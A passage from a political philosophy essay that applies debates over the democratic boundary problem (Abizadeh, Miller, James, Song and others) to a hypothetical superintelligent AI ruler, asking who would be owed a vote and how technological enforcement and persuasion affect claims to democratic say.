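Abizadeh describes the unbounded demos as a "regulative principle", a standard for judging how far actual institutions fall short of democratic legitimacy. Which institutions would best meet that standard depends on circumstances, and he expects people to find out by trial and error. His suggestions include a global federation, a joint body for two neighbours such as the United States and Mexico, and a right for some foreigners to take part in another country's border decisions. He advises against simple majority voting by the world's population.

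The thesis is also compatible with separate jurisdictions. Abizadeh considers five arguments for having them, including cultural diversity and the fear of a world tyranny. He thinks only one, the protection of permanent minorities, could justify letting a community close its own borders, and only in special conditions. The other four support, at most, porous and jointly controlled borders. Under a superintelligent ruler, a worldwide decision could similarly leave land use in the Arctic to the people who live there, but that delegation would have to be justified to everyone.

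Abizadeh uses the argument for women's suffrage to explain how a standard can be useful before any institution meets it. A state that coerced women without giving them a say fell short of its own democratic principles, however its electoral law defined the people. This comparison fits the ruler better than borders. A Zambian whom the United States excludes from its elections lives mainly under Zambian law, whereas a woman missing from the ruler's electoral roll would live her whole life under the ruler's law, just as Swiss women lived under Swiss law before they could vote.

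### Do border laws reach everyone?

In *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, James challenges the argument's claims that border laws coerce all foreigners and that coercion requires democratic justification, as well as the commitment to autonomy that underlies both.

James accepts that border laws are coercive but denies that they reach everyone, and he points out that nobody needs to avoid a fist swung miles away. He once taught in a maximum-security prison, where he had to submit personal information in advance and go through metal detectors and pat-downs. His town also has a maximum-security prison, but he doesn't think it coerces him when he cycles past. It would do so only if a court sentenced him or he began the process of visiting. Border laws also extend some way beyond the border, for instance through visa requirements, but in his view they reach only people who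 take steps to enter.

James also imagines a Canadian woman who wants an abortion. Colombia punished abortion when he was writing, and she could easily travel there, but it would be strange to say that Colombian law coerces her while she is in Ontario. Abizadeh can reply, as he did about Nigeria's law against homosexuality, that the law isn't addressed to people abroad. James's prison example is stronger, because the rules about entering the prison do apply to people outside it, and it still sounds odd to say that they coerce every passing cyclist.

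This objection doesn't apply to a superintelligent ruler, whoever is right about borders. James agrees that residents are subject to their own state's coercion even if they never intend to break its laws, because they are always within its reach. Everyone on Earth would also always be within the ruler's reach.

### Does all coercion require a vote?

James's second objection is that a state owes democratic participation only to people whose subjection is both involuntary and indefinite, because participation is an ongoing form of justification and so suits ongoing coercion. Following Raz, he judges whether subjection is voluntary by people's capacities, options and independence. French people who want cheap beach houses in Côte d'Ivoire usually have all three at home, so they expose themselves to Ivorian border law by choice, and Côte d'Ivoire owes them little justification for keeping them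 out. The Jewish refugees aboard the *St. Louis*, whom Cuba and the United States turned away in 1939, had no such choice. James thinks states owe refugees a strong justification of the hypothetical, liberal kind, even during a temporary stay. He thinks immigrants and long-term refugees should also have access to democratic participation, because their subjection has no end date and leaving becomes harder as they settle.

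This is a sensible way to distinguish a tourist from a resident, but nobody would be a tourist under the ruler. People born under it would be subject to it involuntarily and for life. The generation that set it up is a slightly harder case, since some of them might have chosen it freely. But James allows that subjection a person entered freely can become involuntary once she can't easily leave, and under the ruler nobody could leave at all.

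Miglino also narrows the first premise, by counting only coercion that seriously limits a person's ability to form and pursue a life plan. He judges this by three criteria:

- Quality: does the coercion restrict an important part of life? A part of life counts as important if people need autonomy there to have it elsewhere, or if they generally value autonomy there, as many do in choosing what to eat.
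- Quantity: how many coercive decisions apply to the person?
- Time: how long do they apply?

To be significant, coercion has to restrict something important and last long enough to matter, but it doesn't have to involve many restrictions. A tourist who spends a few days in a country that punishes smoking with ten years in prison is coerced too briefly for it to affect her life plan much. Traffic rules are numerous and permanent, but for most people they don't restrict anything important. A single law requiring everyone to wear a uniform every day would be significant, because clothes can express a person's religion, politics or identity.

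This test is narrower than Abizadeh's, but it gives the same result for borders. Movement is an important part of life and border laws last a long time, so Miglino would include almost everyone in the world in decisions about migration. The ruler's laws as a whole would pass his test even more easily, since they would govern every part of life permanently.

The test works less well for single rules. If a worldwide speed limit doesn't seriously restrict anyone's life plan, the test seems to give nobody a claim to vote on it, yet somebody has to set the limit. Miglino applies his principle to sets of decisions, so one could group the speed limit with more restrictive laws. But then whoever does the grouping influences who can vote.

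Christopher Heath Wellman raises a more basic doubt in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders* (2011), about whether political coercion is legitimate only if everyone coerced has democratic control over it. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Immigration* (2010), illustrates the doubt with a case much like the intruder in the flat. Two criminals want to take his copy of Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* from his house, and he thinks it would be crazy to require a vote among the three of them before he may keep them out.

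Abizadeh had already answered a similar example from David Miller, about an obnoxious neighbour. He argued that a homeowner doesn't have to justify each use of force democratically, because the law of property authorises it. The law itself needs democratic justification, and the neighbour had a right to take part in making it. This won't satisfy someone who thinks people have a moral right to defend their homes whatever the law says. But even if they do, Wellman's example shows only that people may enforce some rights without a vote. Most of what a government does goes beyond enforcing such rights. It decides what counts as property, how much tax people pay and which risks they may impose on each other, and reasonable people disagree about all of these. The example would be more relevant to a ruler that did nothing except prevent murder and war.

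In a passage that the philosopher Mendoza quotes, Wellman says that a legitimate regime must adequately protect its constituents' human rights and respect everyone else's. This test doesn't mention voting, so an AI autocrat could pass it unless the right to vote is itself one of the human rights it must protect. Wellman and Abizadeh may therefore disagree about a benevolent AI even if they agree on all the facts about how it rules.

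James's third objection rests on a related view of Allen Buchanan's. Buchanan distinguishes political legitimacy, the moral justification for wielding political power, from political authority, which also requires that subjects have a duty to obey. He grounds legitimacy in justice and human rights instead of freedom from coercion. Nobody has a right not to be coerced into doing what justice already requires, so a state may punish murder without first getting the murderer's agreement. A state's limited capacity to protect people also justifies limits on its territory. Buchanan thinks legitimacy itself requires democratic authorisation, but only once a state has the institutional resources for it.

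James uses this to reverse the order of Abizadeh's argument. The world doesn't need a global demos to approve existing borders, but if a global state came into being, people would then have to make it democratic. The ruler is such a state. It can enforce the law everywhere, and if it can govern eight billion people, it can presumably count their votes. Buchanan's view therefore also supports giving people worldwide a say under the ruler, although it allows for a delay. If an AI took control during a war that made elections impossible, Buchanan might call its rule temporarily legitimate, provided it protected human rights, but under Abizadeh's principle there would still be a democratic deficit.

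### Song's case for a stable demos

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, objects to the unbounded demos on democratic grounds. She argues that democracy requires political equality, including equal opportunities for influence, and that people are more likely to achieve this if they feel some solidarity with each other. Solidarity makes them willing to listen, compromise and pay for redistribution, which reduces the political advantages of wealth.

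Song identifies two ways a coercion principle threatens these conditions. One is instability. If each decision had its own set of subjects, it would need its own electorate, so people would spend much of their time arguing about who may vote, and representatives wouldn't know whom they represented. The other is size. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, perhaps because people there think their votes are more likely to matter. Some researchers have found that large countries are no less democratic than small ones, but Song doubts their measures. One well-known index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

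Song concludes that territorial states should set the boundaries of the demos because they secure people's rights, are the main places where solidarity has developed, and give representatives a definite group to answer to. A world state would solve the problem of instability, but she rejects it because it could become a tyranny, impose cultural uniformity and leave each person with very little influence. The superintelligent ruler's electorate would be more than ten thousand times as large as Malta's population of about half a million.

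These are good reasons not to build a superintelligent ruler, or to leave as much as possible to local governments if someone does build one. They are much weaker reasons for excluding people from its electorate. If the ruler governs everyone anyway, restricting the vote to Europeans would give each European more influence and everyone else none, which would not advance political equality. Song also wants the demos to match the institution that secures people's rights. Under the ruler, that institution would cover the Earth, so this part of her case points toward a worldwide demos. She also thinks the coercion principle can supplement her territorial one by supporting votes for resident noncitizens, provided this is compatible with political equality for existing citizens.

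### A ruler that coerces everyone directly

Applied to the superintelligent ruler, the argument no longer needs a premise about borders:

1. Whoever exercises coercive political power owes a democratic justification to everyone over whom they exercise it.
2. The people who make the ruler's rules exercise coercive political power, through the ruler, over everyone on Earth.
3. So they owe everyone on Earth a democratic justification.

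The second premise now follows from the description of the ruler. Someone can accept it while agreeing with James about the prison and the cyclist. Miller's view that merely preventing people from doing something isn't coercion might exempt some of the ruler's laws, but a government that levies taxes also compels people to act.

The unbounded demos thesis also matters less here. If "everyone" means "every member", the only people excluded would be those who spend their lives under the ruler without counting as members, and neither James nor Song gives a good reason for having such a group.

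The argument then depends entirely on its first premise, which Abizadeh assumes. James objects that Abizadeh never argues for preferring actual participation to hypothetical justification. Abizadeh can fairly reply that he was addressing committed democrats, who already accept the premise. But someone who would rather live under a wise machine than under a worldwide electorate isn't contradicting herself, and the 2008 argument gives her no reason to change her mind. A democrat would have to convince her either that living under good laws chosen by others is a loss in itself, or that she can't rely on those laws staying good.

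## Miller's reply that prevention is not coercion

David Miller replies to Abizadeh mostly by arguing that governments coerce far fewer people than Abizadeh supposes, rather than by denying that coercion gives people a claim to a vote. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), Miller distinguishes coercing people from merely preventing them from doing something, and concludes that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to help decide the controls. Abizadeh answered in the same issue of *Political Theory*. If Miller is right, a superintelligent ruler that did very little might rule the whole world without owing anyone a vote.

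### Forcing and preventing

Miller defines coercion as forcing someone to take a fairly specific course of action by threatening her with something bad if she doesn't. Nguyen (2014), in *The Debate of Immigration*, gives Miller's example of a mugger who threatens to stab his victim unless she hands over her cash. Prevention closes one option and leaves others open. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, illustrates the difference with a man holding a gun to your head. He coerces you if he orders you to give him your wallet, but if he orders you not to touch his, that is only prevention, because you can still walk away.

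Miller agrees that prevention needs some justification, since it limits freedom. He thinks that the more options it closes, the closer it comes to coercion. But if an adequate range of options remains, he sees no damage to the person's autonomy and no reason to include her in the decision. He and Abizadeh both use Raz's conditions of autonomy, but they disagree about independence. As Nguyen explains, Miller doubts that ruling out one course of action takes away a person's independence if she can still choose among plenty of others. Abizadeh replies that this equates independence with having enough options, which Raz listed as a separate condition.

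Miller applies the distinction to borders by imagining a state surrounded by a barrier that nobody can cross without permission. The barrier blocks people who reach it, but nobody makes them do anything in particular. Miller accepts that officers coerce people when they handcuff them and put them on planes, or force their boats to turn round, but he considers closing the border to be prevention. Abizadeh disagrees even about the barrier. He counts physical barriers as a use of force because they restrict the space in which a body can move.

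In the Blog of the APA's *Dangerous Daydreams* (2024), the political theorist Edward Hall objects that the barrier has almost nothing in common with actual border controls. Hall also accuses Miller of moving from the claim that some ways of closing a border aren't coercive to the claim that closing a border is "properly understood as preventative". Mendoza gives the example of a strategy the United States adopted in 1994, which was to make illegal entry so dangerous that people wouldn't try it. In roughly the first ten years, at least 3,218 migrants died trying to cross from Mexico. Mendoza argues that Miller would have to call this prevention, since the migrants could have stayed where they were. These are good reasons not to rely on the barrier in a debate about real borders. However, a superintelligent ruler might be able to build barriers that work, which would make Miller's unusual case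 the normal one.

### Jane, the landowner and the neighbour

In one of Miller's examples, which Nguyen describes, Peter wants to take Jane to a Thai restaurant, and she says she'll have dinner with him anywhere else. Peter can still choose among many restaurants, so it would be silly to say that he has lost his independence. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010), a blog post about the exchange, explains Miller's view with a refused marriage proposal. The suitor can still marry someone else.

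Abizadeh agrees about Peter but points out that Jane threatens him only with her absence. Suppose she credibly threatens to kill him or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still eat everywhere else, so on Miller's definition she is only preventing him, yet she is plainly coercing him. This seems right, and it shows that how someone closes an option matters as well as how many options are left. Locking Peter up, unlike withholding her company, is not something Jane is entitled to do.

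Entitlement may also explain the case of Mendoza's gunman. If he told you not to touch *your own* wallet, he would still be closing only one option, but everyone would call it robbery. People probably find it natural to say that he merely "prevents" you from taking his wallet because they assume he has a right to keep it. If so, they use the word "prevention" when they already think he needs no permission from you, so the word doesn't explain why he needs none.

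In another of Miller's examples, a Scottish landowner threatens to have anyone shot who sets foot on his remote island, where most people will never want to go. Nguyen quotes Miller's term for this, "hypothetical coercion", meaning that a person would expose herself to coercion only if she decided to do a certain thing. Miller holds that such threats have no bearing on most people's autonomy, because most people never think about doing most of the things the threats forbid.

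Abizadeh answers with the happy slave from his 2008 article, whom he now calls a happy servant. She is content, but her master would beat her if she tried to leave. To show that her contentment doesn't matter, he borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that if only obstacles to what people want made them less free, they could become freer by wanting less. Miller might say that the island differs from the servant's case because hardly anyone could come to want to land there. Abizadeh replies that he is at least as likely to want to land on the island as to want to murder someone, and he is sure that the law against murder subjects him to coercion.

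The comparison with murder won't persuade Miller, who thinks the law against murder has no effect on the autonomy of someone who would never kill. The servant is a better example, but people may be troubled by her situation because she has a master. If a stranger with no other power over her threatened to beat her for visiting a certain rock in the Antarctic, that threat would seem much less serious than her master's, although it has the same form. The difference seems to be that her master's threat determines where and with whom she spends her life.

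Nguyen finds a strange consequence in Miller's position. If two states had identical border laws but foreigners wanted to enter only one of them, only that state would be coercing them. Miller could accept this, because he cares about what laws do to people's lives. But people would then gain and lose claims to a vote as their wishes changed, and a government would have to know what people wanted before it knew whom to consult. A superintelligent ruler might be able to predict those wishes, but it would be odd for people's right to vote to depend on the ruler's predictions.

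In the third example, a neighbour keeps trying to enter Miller's house until Miller calls the police to remove him. Miller denies that keeping the neighbour out coerced him, since every other option remained open to him. Abizadeh answers that the neighbour had a right to help make the law of property. Nguyen thinks this misses Miller's point, because privacy or safety might justify keeping the neighbour out whether or not he had a vote. That seems true of a single house, but it's less convincing for the whole system of property, which also determines who has a house.

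### Hayek on avoidable coercion

Abizadeh traces Miller's position to Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political philosopher. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that laws don't normally coerce anyone if they are general, apply impartially, and carry penalties that people can predict and avoid. On this view, taxes are coercive because the state makes people pay no matter what they do, but a law against murder isn't, because people can avoid the penalty by not murdering anyone.

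Abizadeh thinks Hayek confused a threat with its execution. Hayek began by using "coercion" only for threats, not for the direct use of force. But when he said that people can avoid coercion by obeying the law, he must have meant the direct use of force, since someone who obeys a threat has still been threatened. A victim who hands over her money avoids being stabbed, but the mugger has still coerced her. The libertarian Ronald Hamowy also objected that, on Hayek's account, it isn't coercive to threaten to kill someone if he buys from a certain shop, provided that he can shop elsewhere.

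Miller had criticised Hayek on the same ground in *Market, State and Community* (1989), which Abizadeh quotes against Miller. Miller's example was a preventive rule of the form "Don't do X; if you do, Y will happen to you". He wrote that someone who knows the rule can avoid the penalty but has still been coerced. For Miller, the clearest evidence of this is that "my behaviour has been altered by the threat".

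The quotation seriously weakens the idea that preventive laws never coerce. It doesn't affect what Miller says about hypothetical coercion, because his evidence of coercion in 1989 was a change in behaviour. A thief who stays at home for fear of prison has changed his behaviour, while someone who would never steal has not. Miller could therefore consistently hold that a preventive law coerces only the people it deters. But this would be an absurd basis for deciding who may vote, since only people who would otherwise steal would get a vote on the law against theft.

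Abizadeh also conceded to Miller that it is a substantive claim that coercive threats invade autonomy, although his 2008 article had made it look true by definition. He therefore has to show that threats of physical force invade autonomy even when they leave people with plenty of options. He still argues that such threats interfere with a person's use of her own body.

### What the reply would exempt

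Abizadeh thinks Miller's distinction would exempt a vast range of laws, perhaps most, from democratic justification. Criminal law and much of property law mainly forbid things. Miller makes an exception for prohibitions that leave people without an adequate range of options, but laws against theft, assault and trespass don't do that. Abizadeh calls the result "a straightforward abandonment of democratic theory" and says he has trouble believing that Miller, a staunch democrat, means it.

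Suppose a committee of unelected experts wrote every prohibition in a country's laws, while an elected parliament dealt with taxes, jury service and conscription. The committee would decide what counts as fraud or libel, whether people may take drugs or help a dying relative end her life, and how long offenders spend in prison. Most democrats would surely object to this arrangement, and they would be right to, but they would have no grounds for objecting if prohibitions didn't need democratic justification.

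In a later article, published in 2020 and included in Bowman's collection, Miller suggests a solution while answering an objection from Robert Goodin. Goodin had pointed out that states now make terrorism and drug trafficking crimes wherever they happen, so the all-subjected principle would seem to give almost everyone in the world a vote in many countries. Miller answers that few people outside the United States knew, before they read Goodin, that American prosecutors could charge them with such crimes. In his view, subjection gives someone a claim to be included only when it shapes her life by opening some options and closing others, and a hypothetical threat doesn't do that.

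This life-shaping test avoids most of that drawback. A woman in Norway lives under Norwegian criminal, property, tax and family law, and together these laws shape her life even if each prohibition leaves her with plenty to do. She therefore has a claim to a say in all of them, including the law against murder. The test also handles the examples of the servant and the landowner better than the distinction between coercion and prevention did. The master's threat shapes the happy servant's life, whereas the Scottish landowner's threat shapes hardly anyone's. On this test, Miller could agree with Abizadeh about the servant and still disagree with him about the island.

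The test is vague about how much shaping is enough. In an ordinary state, this uncertainty affects a small part of the population, such as seasonal workers who live under the state's laws for part of each year, but it could affect everyone under a superintelligent ruler with narrow powers.

### Coercion that needs no vote

Miller has another argument, which would work even if Abizadeh were right that preventive laws coerce people. *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination* argues that people who use coercion for a legitimate purpose, such as defending rights under threat, must be able to justify it, but needn't do so by giving the people they coerce a vote. Miller's example is a women-only recreation club that hires guards because a few men keep coming in to stare at the women. The guards sometimes throw the men out by force. Miller asks why anyone would think these men should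 help decide the club's policies.

The example resembles Wellman's two burglars, and Abizadeh could answer it in the same way. The men have a claim to a say in the laws that allow the guards to throw them out, though not in how the club is run. This answer is especially relevant to a superintelligent ruler, because the ruler is like a legislature. The club acts under laws that the men can help to make, whereas the people who write the ruler's rules act under no higher law unless they have made one themselves.

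Still, Miller's point about defending rights may apply to some of the ruler's rules. Stopping someone from releasing a deadly virus is a very clear case of defending rights. The blog post *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* offers a Kantian reason to go further. It objects that Miller and Abizadeh both treat coercion as an intrusion on an autonomy that people have before any politics. For Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and the authority to coerce people is part of what right means. A Kantian might therefore think a ruler needs no special justification for stopping someone from building a bomb. But somebody must still turn the universal law into particular rules, and Kant's formula doesn't specify who.

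### A minimal ruler and a comprehensive ruler

Two imaginary rulers illustrate the practical difference between the two views. A minimal ruler stops people from building nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and does nothing else. A comprehensive ruler also assigns people their resources, their work and where they live. Both enforce their rules everywhere, and nobody can leave.

Everyone would have a claim to a say under the comprehensive ruler, whichever view is right. It might order a nurse in Manila to move to Oslo, work in a particular hospital and live in a particular flat. This is coercion even on Miller's narrow definition, because the ruler forces her into a specific course of action. Its rules also shape her life about as thoroughly as rules can. Even if she likes Oslo, she still has a claim, as the happy servant does.

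Under the minimal ruler, Miller's view may give nobody a claim to a say. Most people never consider making nerve gas, so the threat against them is purely hypothetical. Even a weapons scientist who loses her job keeps an adequate range of options, because she can choose from many other careers and the ruler doesn't force her into any of them. On Abizadeh's view, everyone has a claim, because the ruler stands ready to use force on anyone who tries to build a weapon. Abizadeh says this would be true even if the order to use force were secret.

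| Test | Minimal ruler | Comprehensive ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miller (2010): does the ruler force people into specific actions, or leave them too few options? | No one has a claim | Everyone has a claim |
| Miller (2020): do the ruler's rules actually shape people's lives? | Perhaps no one has a claim | Everyone has a claim |
| Abizadeh: does the ruler threaten people with force, or stand ready to use it on them? | Everyone has a claim | Everyone has a claim |

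The "perhaps" is there because a real minimal ruler would be hard to keep minimal. To stop people from making biological weapons anywhere on Earth, it would have to monitor laboratories and control who could order dangerous strains of bacteria. A microbiologist might have to abandon a vaccine project she had planned for ten years. Because the rules would shape her life, Miller's test might include her and her colleagues while leaving out everyone else. The electorate would then consist mostly of the people the rules regulate, which is the same unwelcome result as in the case where only data-centre operators vote on data centres.

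Some losses would fall on whole peoples. A small country might rely on nuclear weapons to deter a much larger neighbour. Miller's test applies to the lives of individuals, and no citizen loses an option when the ruler dismantles the weapons, since none could have built a missile alone. But Miller also thinks collective self-determination has great value, because many people want to be able to see their society's decisions as their own. The citizens could appeal to this value to demand a say in whether the ruler disarms them. Miller limits such claims by the equal claims of other groups and by everyone's human rights, so he might answer that no people was entitled to threaten foreign cities. That answer would concern whether the ban is just, and the citizens might still ask who should decide that.

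Abizadeh's view includes all these people. He would also allow the size of a person's say to depend partly on how much the closed option matters to her, so a microbiologist could have more influence than a retired teacher. But his reason for including the teacher is odd. On his account, people have a claim to a say in the ban because the ruler would use force on them if they tried to start an epidemic, whereas most people would want a say because they don't want to die in one. This difference matters if the voters consider repealing the ban. Having no ban would coerce nobody, so the coercion principle alone gives people no complaint about living without one, even though they would be in much greater danger.

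Miller seems closer to the truth than Abizadeh about why the ban matters so little to most people's freedom, but Abizadeh seems closer about who should be consulted. People can reasonably disagree about what the ban should cover, such as whether it should apply to swarms of armed drones or to research that makes a virus more infectious in order to study it. The minimal ruler can't avoid these questions by doing very little, and people's contentment with a short list of prohibitions doesn't settle who should write it.

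### One option, closed everywhere and for good

All of Miller's examples of prevention leave people with substitutes. Peter can go to an Italian restaurant, the rejected suitor can propose to someone else, and an immigrant whom one country turns away may be able to enter another. Miller also argues that Oxford and Harvard can reject applicants without giving them a vote, even though rejection may seriously set back their lives. But those applicants can usually study somewhere else. If a single office decided who could go to university anywhere in the world, rejected applicants would have a much stronger case for some control over that office.

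A worldwide ruler who forbids something closes that option everywhere at once. On Miller's 2010 definition this is still prevention, since it doesn't force anyone to do anything in particular. But it may leave people without adequate options, depending on what the ruler forbids. If nobody on Earth may ever build a nuclear weapon, almost everyone can live as before. A permanent worldwide ban on practising religion closes only one kind of activity, and people can still work, travel, marry and have children, but it destroys what many believers live for. Miller can say that their options are no longer adequate only if adequacy depends on what people care about as well as on how many options they have.

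If the ban on religion lasted a week, Miller could reasonably call the threat against atheists hypothetical, because they don't want to practise a religion. But a woman who is an atheist at 20 can't be sure what she will believe at 50, and under a permanent ban she could never act on a change of mind. Fewer threats are therefore merely hypothetical when a ban is permanent. Permanence matters less for the weapons ban, because very few people ever come to want a nerve agent. So closing a single option everywhere and for good can still count as mere prevention, as long as hardly anyone will ever have a serious reason to want it.

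It doesn't follow that a ruler can justify its prohibitions one at a time. It could forbid every occupation except farming through separate rules, each closing one career and leaving others open. Everyone would then have to farm or be idle, although no rule required anyone to farm. Miller remarks that prevention comes closer to coercion as it closes more options. This covers the farming case only if one judges all the rules together, including later ones.

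Honohan (2014), in *Domination and migration*, gives a different reason to look beyond the option that a rule closes. After setting out the dispute between Miller and Abizadeh, Honohan proposes judging border controls by whether they dominate people, that is, leave them dependent on someone with unchecked power over them. Domination can exist without interference, and closing only one option doesn't rule it out. It is more intense if the powerful party can interfere easily and severely, and more extensive if the interference can reach more areas of life.

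On this view, a minimal ruler is worrying because of what else it could do. A machine that can shut down any laboratory in the world can probably shut down any newspaper too. If a hundred people control its instructions, everyone else lives at their mercy, even in years when the machine does nothing except look for bombs. To remedy domination at borders, Honohan proposes a publicly secured legal status for migrants, a higher law that limits what states may do to them, and ways for them to contest decisions, rather than a vote for every foreigner. The equivalent here might be a fixed rule that limits the machine to policing weapons, and a court to which anyone can appeal.

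Someone would have to write that rule, and the choice between a minimal ruler and a comprehensive one would shape everyone's life far more than the weapons ban does. Under Miller's test, people may therefore get a say in whether the ruler stays minimal, even if they get none in the ban itself. He could reply that a comprehensive ruler is only hypothetical while the minimal one keeps to its limits. But in Bowman's collection he argues that subjects should have a vote because it protects them against the *risk* of domination, and they need that protection before the ruler's powers expand.

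## Rule that makes disobedience impossible

Abizadeh and Miller disagree about which threats and barriers give people a claim to a say, but both have in mind a state whose subjects can break its laws and sometimes do. A superintelligent ruler might make disobedience impossible. It could design boats, cars and buildings so that nobody can do what the rules forbid, or talk people out of wanting to. If it did this well enough, it might never threaten or punish anyone, and a principle that grants a say only to people who are coerced might then exclude everyone.

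Legal scholars have studied milder versions of this for years. Lucy's *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* takes the term "technological management" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. It means designing products and places, or automating processes, to exclude certain actions or the people who would otherwise carry them out. To slow traffic, a legislature sets a speed limit, announces a fine and tries to catch offenders, while a technological manager builds cars that can't exceed the limit. Von Ungern-Sternberg's *Automated law enforcement* (2025) gives as examples filters that block uploads of illegal content and a car that runs only if the driver is fit and sober.

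Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structures" for government-required measures that prevent people from doing what ordinary criminal law would only forbid. A car that brakes by itself at a red light is an impossibility structure, but even a camera that catches every driver who runs the light is ordinary deterrence.

### One rule, four methods

Suppose the voters decide that nobody may fish on the high seas, more than 200 nautical miles from any coast. The ruler could announce that it will imprison anyone who does. It could put steel gates across every harbour that stay shut to boats heading for the high seas. It could, without explanation, stop every winch from lowering a net beyond the 200-mile line, so that a skipper would think hers was faulty. Or it could use schools, films and personal AI assistants to influence people until nobody wanted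 to fish there.

| Method | Is it a coercive threat, on Abizadeh's account? | Is it a coercive act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published prison sentence | Yes, for people who know about it and want to avoid prison | Yes, if the ruler has authorised force and can use it |
| Harbour gates | No, because nobody announces a penalty | Yes, because they restrict where people can move |
| Winches that silently refuse | No | Unclear |
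| Persuasion | No | No |

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects that AI agents could discover and penalise even the most minor offences. Even perfect detection would not change the first row, because a threat that is always carried out is still a threat. The gates count as coercion because Abizadeh treats physical barriers as force, though Miller would call them prevention.

The winch is harder to classify. It carries no message and no penalty, so it isn't a threat. The lack of a message doesn't rule out a coercive act, since Abizadeh wrote in 2010 that a secret directive authorising force subjects a person to coercion just as much as a published law does. But his reason was that somebody stands ready to use the force, and nobody needs to use force on the skipper, because her winch stops.

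The winch meets the condition that Abizadeh treats as necessary for a coercive act, because somebody has intentionally removed an option the skipper would otherwise have had. It doesn't meet the condition he treats as sufficient, which is force against her body or a limit on the space in which it can move. He leaves open whether other ways of removing options in advance are coercive. There is good reason to say this one is, because the winch, like the soldier who closes a mountain road, subjects the skipper to someone's will, even though she mistakes it for something more like a rockfall.

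Persuasion meets neither definition. The harbour is open, the winch works and nobody will punish a skipper who fishes, but she no longer wants to. Drugs might be different. Rich mentions drugs that suppress offenders' sexual urges, and the far-fetched possibility of a government putting drugs in the water supply to remove criminal urges. Abizadeh's definition of physical force includes acting on a person's body. That fits a drug in the skipper's water better than a conversation, though both might leave her with the same wishes.

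Few real cases would be this pure. Rich expects that some people will always find a way round an impossibility structure, so the law must keep the conduct criminal to punish them. If the ruler would send a patrol ship to stop a skipper who built her own winch, then all the winches are backed by an authorisation of force. Everyone would then be subject to coercion on Abizadeh's account, including people who think that winches just break a lot. Similarly, a ruler that tries persuasion first but would use force on the few who persist has already subjected everyone to coercion. If it would let those few fish, it isn't really enforcing the ban. So the coercion principle fails to count people only when design or persuasion works so reliably that the ruler keeps no force in reserve. No government today could make either that reliable, but a superintelligence might.

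### What people lose when they can't disobey

The case for making crimes impossible is strong. Rich points out that impossibility structures apply to everyone equally, whereas police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue, sometimes on the basis of race. Impossibility structures also spare people prison and the damage it does to their families. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values that AI systems should follow, notes that most lawbreaking is self-interested conduct such as fraud, theft and bribery, rather than civil disobedience against unjust laws. A ruler that made murder impossible would save several hundred thousand lives a year.

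But some people break a law because they think it is wrong, and this is one way that bad laws come to an end. In the United States, people can challenge a law by appealing against a conviction under it. Rich gives three examples:

- Virginia convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of breaking its ban on interracial marriage, and their appeal overturned the ban in 1967.
- Texas convicted Gregory Lee Johnson of burning a flag, and the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1989.
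- Texas convicted John Geddes Lawrence and Tyron Garner of having gay sex, and the court struck down that law in 2003.

If Texas had been able to make every flag fireproof, Johnson would have had no conviction to appeal.

Protesters also use disobedience to make a point. Opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards, and civil rights activists held sit-ins despite trespass laws. Rich thinks that breaking the law can be a critical part of the message. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that civil disobedience is more conscientious than private refusal because it is communicative, a view that Delmas (2015) reviews in *False Convictions and True Conscience*. *Domination and Disobedience* (2018) argues that disobedience is also a legitimate way to put pressure on people in power, even in a democracy, because inequalities of power can distort public debate. People left off the ruler's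 electoral roll might have no other say.

Conscientious refusal works differently, because the refuser declines to do something that the law requires. Gates and winches can't make a pacifist fight, but technological management can also remove people from an activity altogether. A ruler with robot soldiers doesn't need to ask a pacifist to serve, so she never gets an order to refuse. Similarly, if there are no human police officers, nobody on the force can refuse to fire on a crowd. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI enforcement could suppress civil disobedience, obstruct legal reform and give unprecedented power to the humans who control the AI agents.

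Lucy argues that technological management takes something even from people who would never break a law. People can understand a legal rule and decide whether to comply, but a car that can't speed leaves the driver no such decision. One reply is that people could use the time and attention they save for choices that matter more. Lucy doubts this will happen, because the companies developing the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency. That is a reason to distrust those companies, but it may not apply to a ruler that carries out a worldwide vote.

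People also need to know that a rule is stopping them before they can object to it. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that kept the car from starting unless the driver wore a seat belt. Drivers noticed and complained of Big Brother, and Congress barred regulators from requiring it. But a skipper who thinks her winch is broken will complain to the manufacturer rather than to the government. Rich argues that when people don't realise the government has removed an option, they may not know to object, and the law may never change to reflect new public opinion.

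A device may also enforce something different from the rule that people voted for. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, found a deliberate gap between a clear written rule and what the system enforces. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, describes the hope that AI could perfect legal norms so that each always gave a single correct answer, and asks whether this is a false ideal. The baseball study suggests that even a clear rule leaves something for the designers to decide. Voters who approved the fishing ban would therefore need some control over what the winches do.

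The ruler could replace part of what people lose by letting anyone challenge a rule in court without breaking it first, and by making each winch display the rule that stopped it. Rich suggests that automated systems should keep meaningful records of their decisions and that people should be able to contest the technology. These measures would largely replace the test case, but not the pressure that protesters can exert, since a government can ignore a petition more easily than a blocked street. This is one reason to agree with *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that perfect enforcement may become feasible and still be undesirable.

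### Which kinds of power should count?

A defender of the coercion principle could accept that people ruled purely by persuasion have no claim under it. The skipper does what she wants, and nobody would stop her if she wanted something else. If the ruler lied to her, she can complain about the lie. But on this view, a ruler that threatened ten million fishers with prison would owe them all a say, and it could avoid that duty by changing their wishes instead, which is a more thorough form of control. It could also persuade them not to want a vote.

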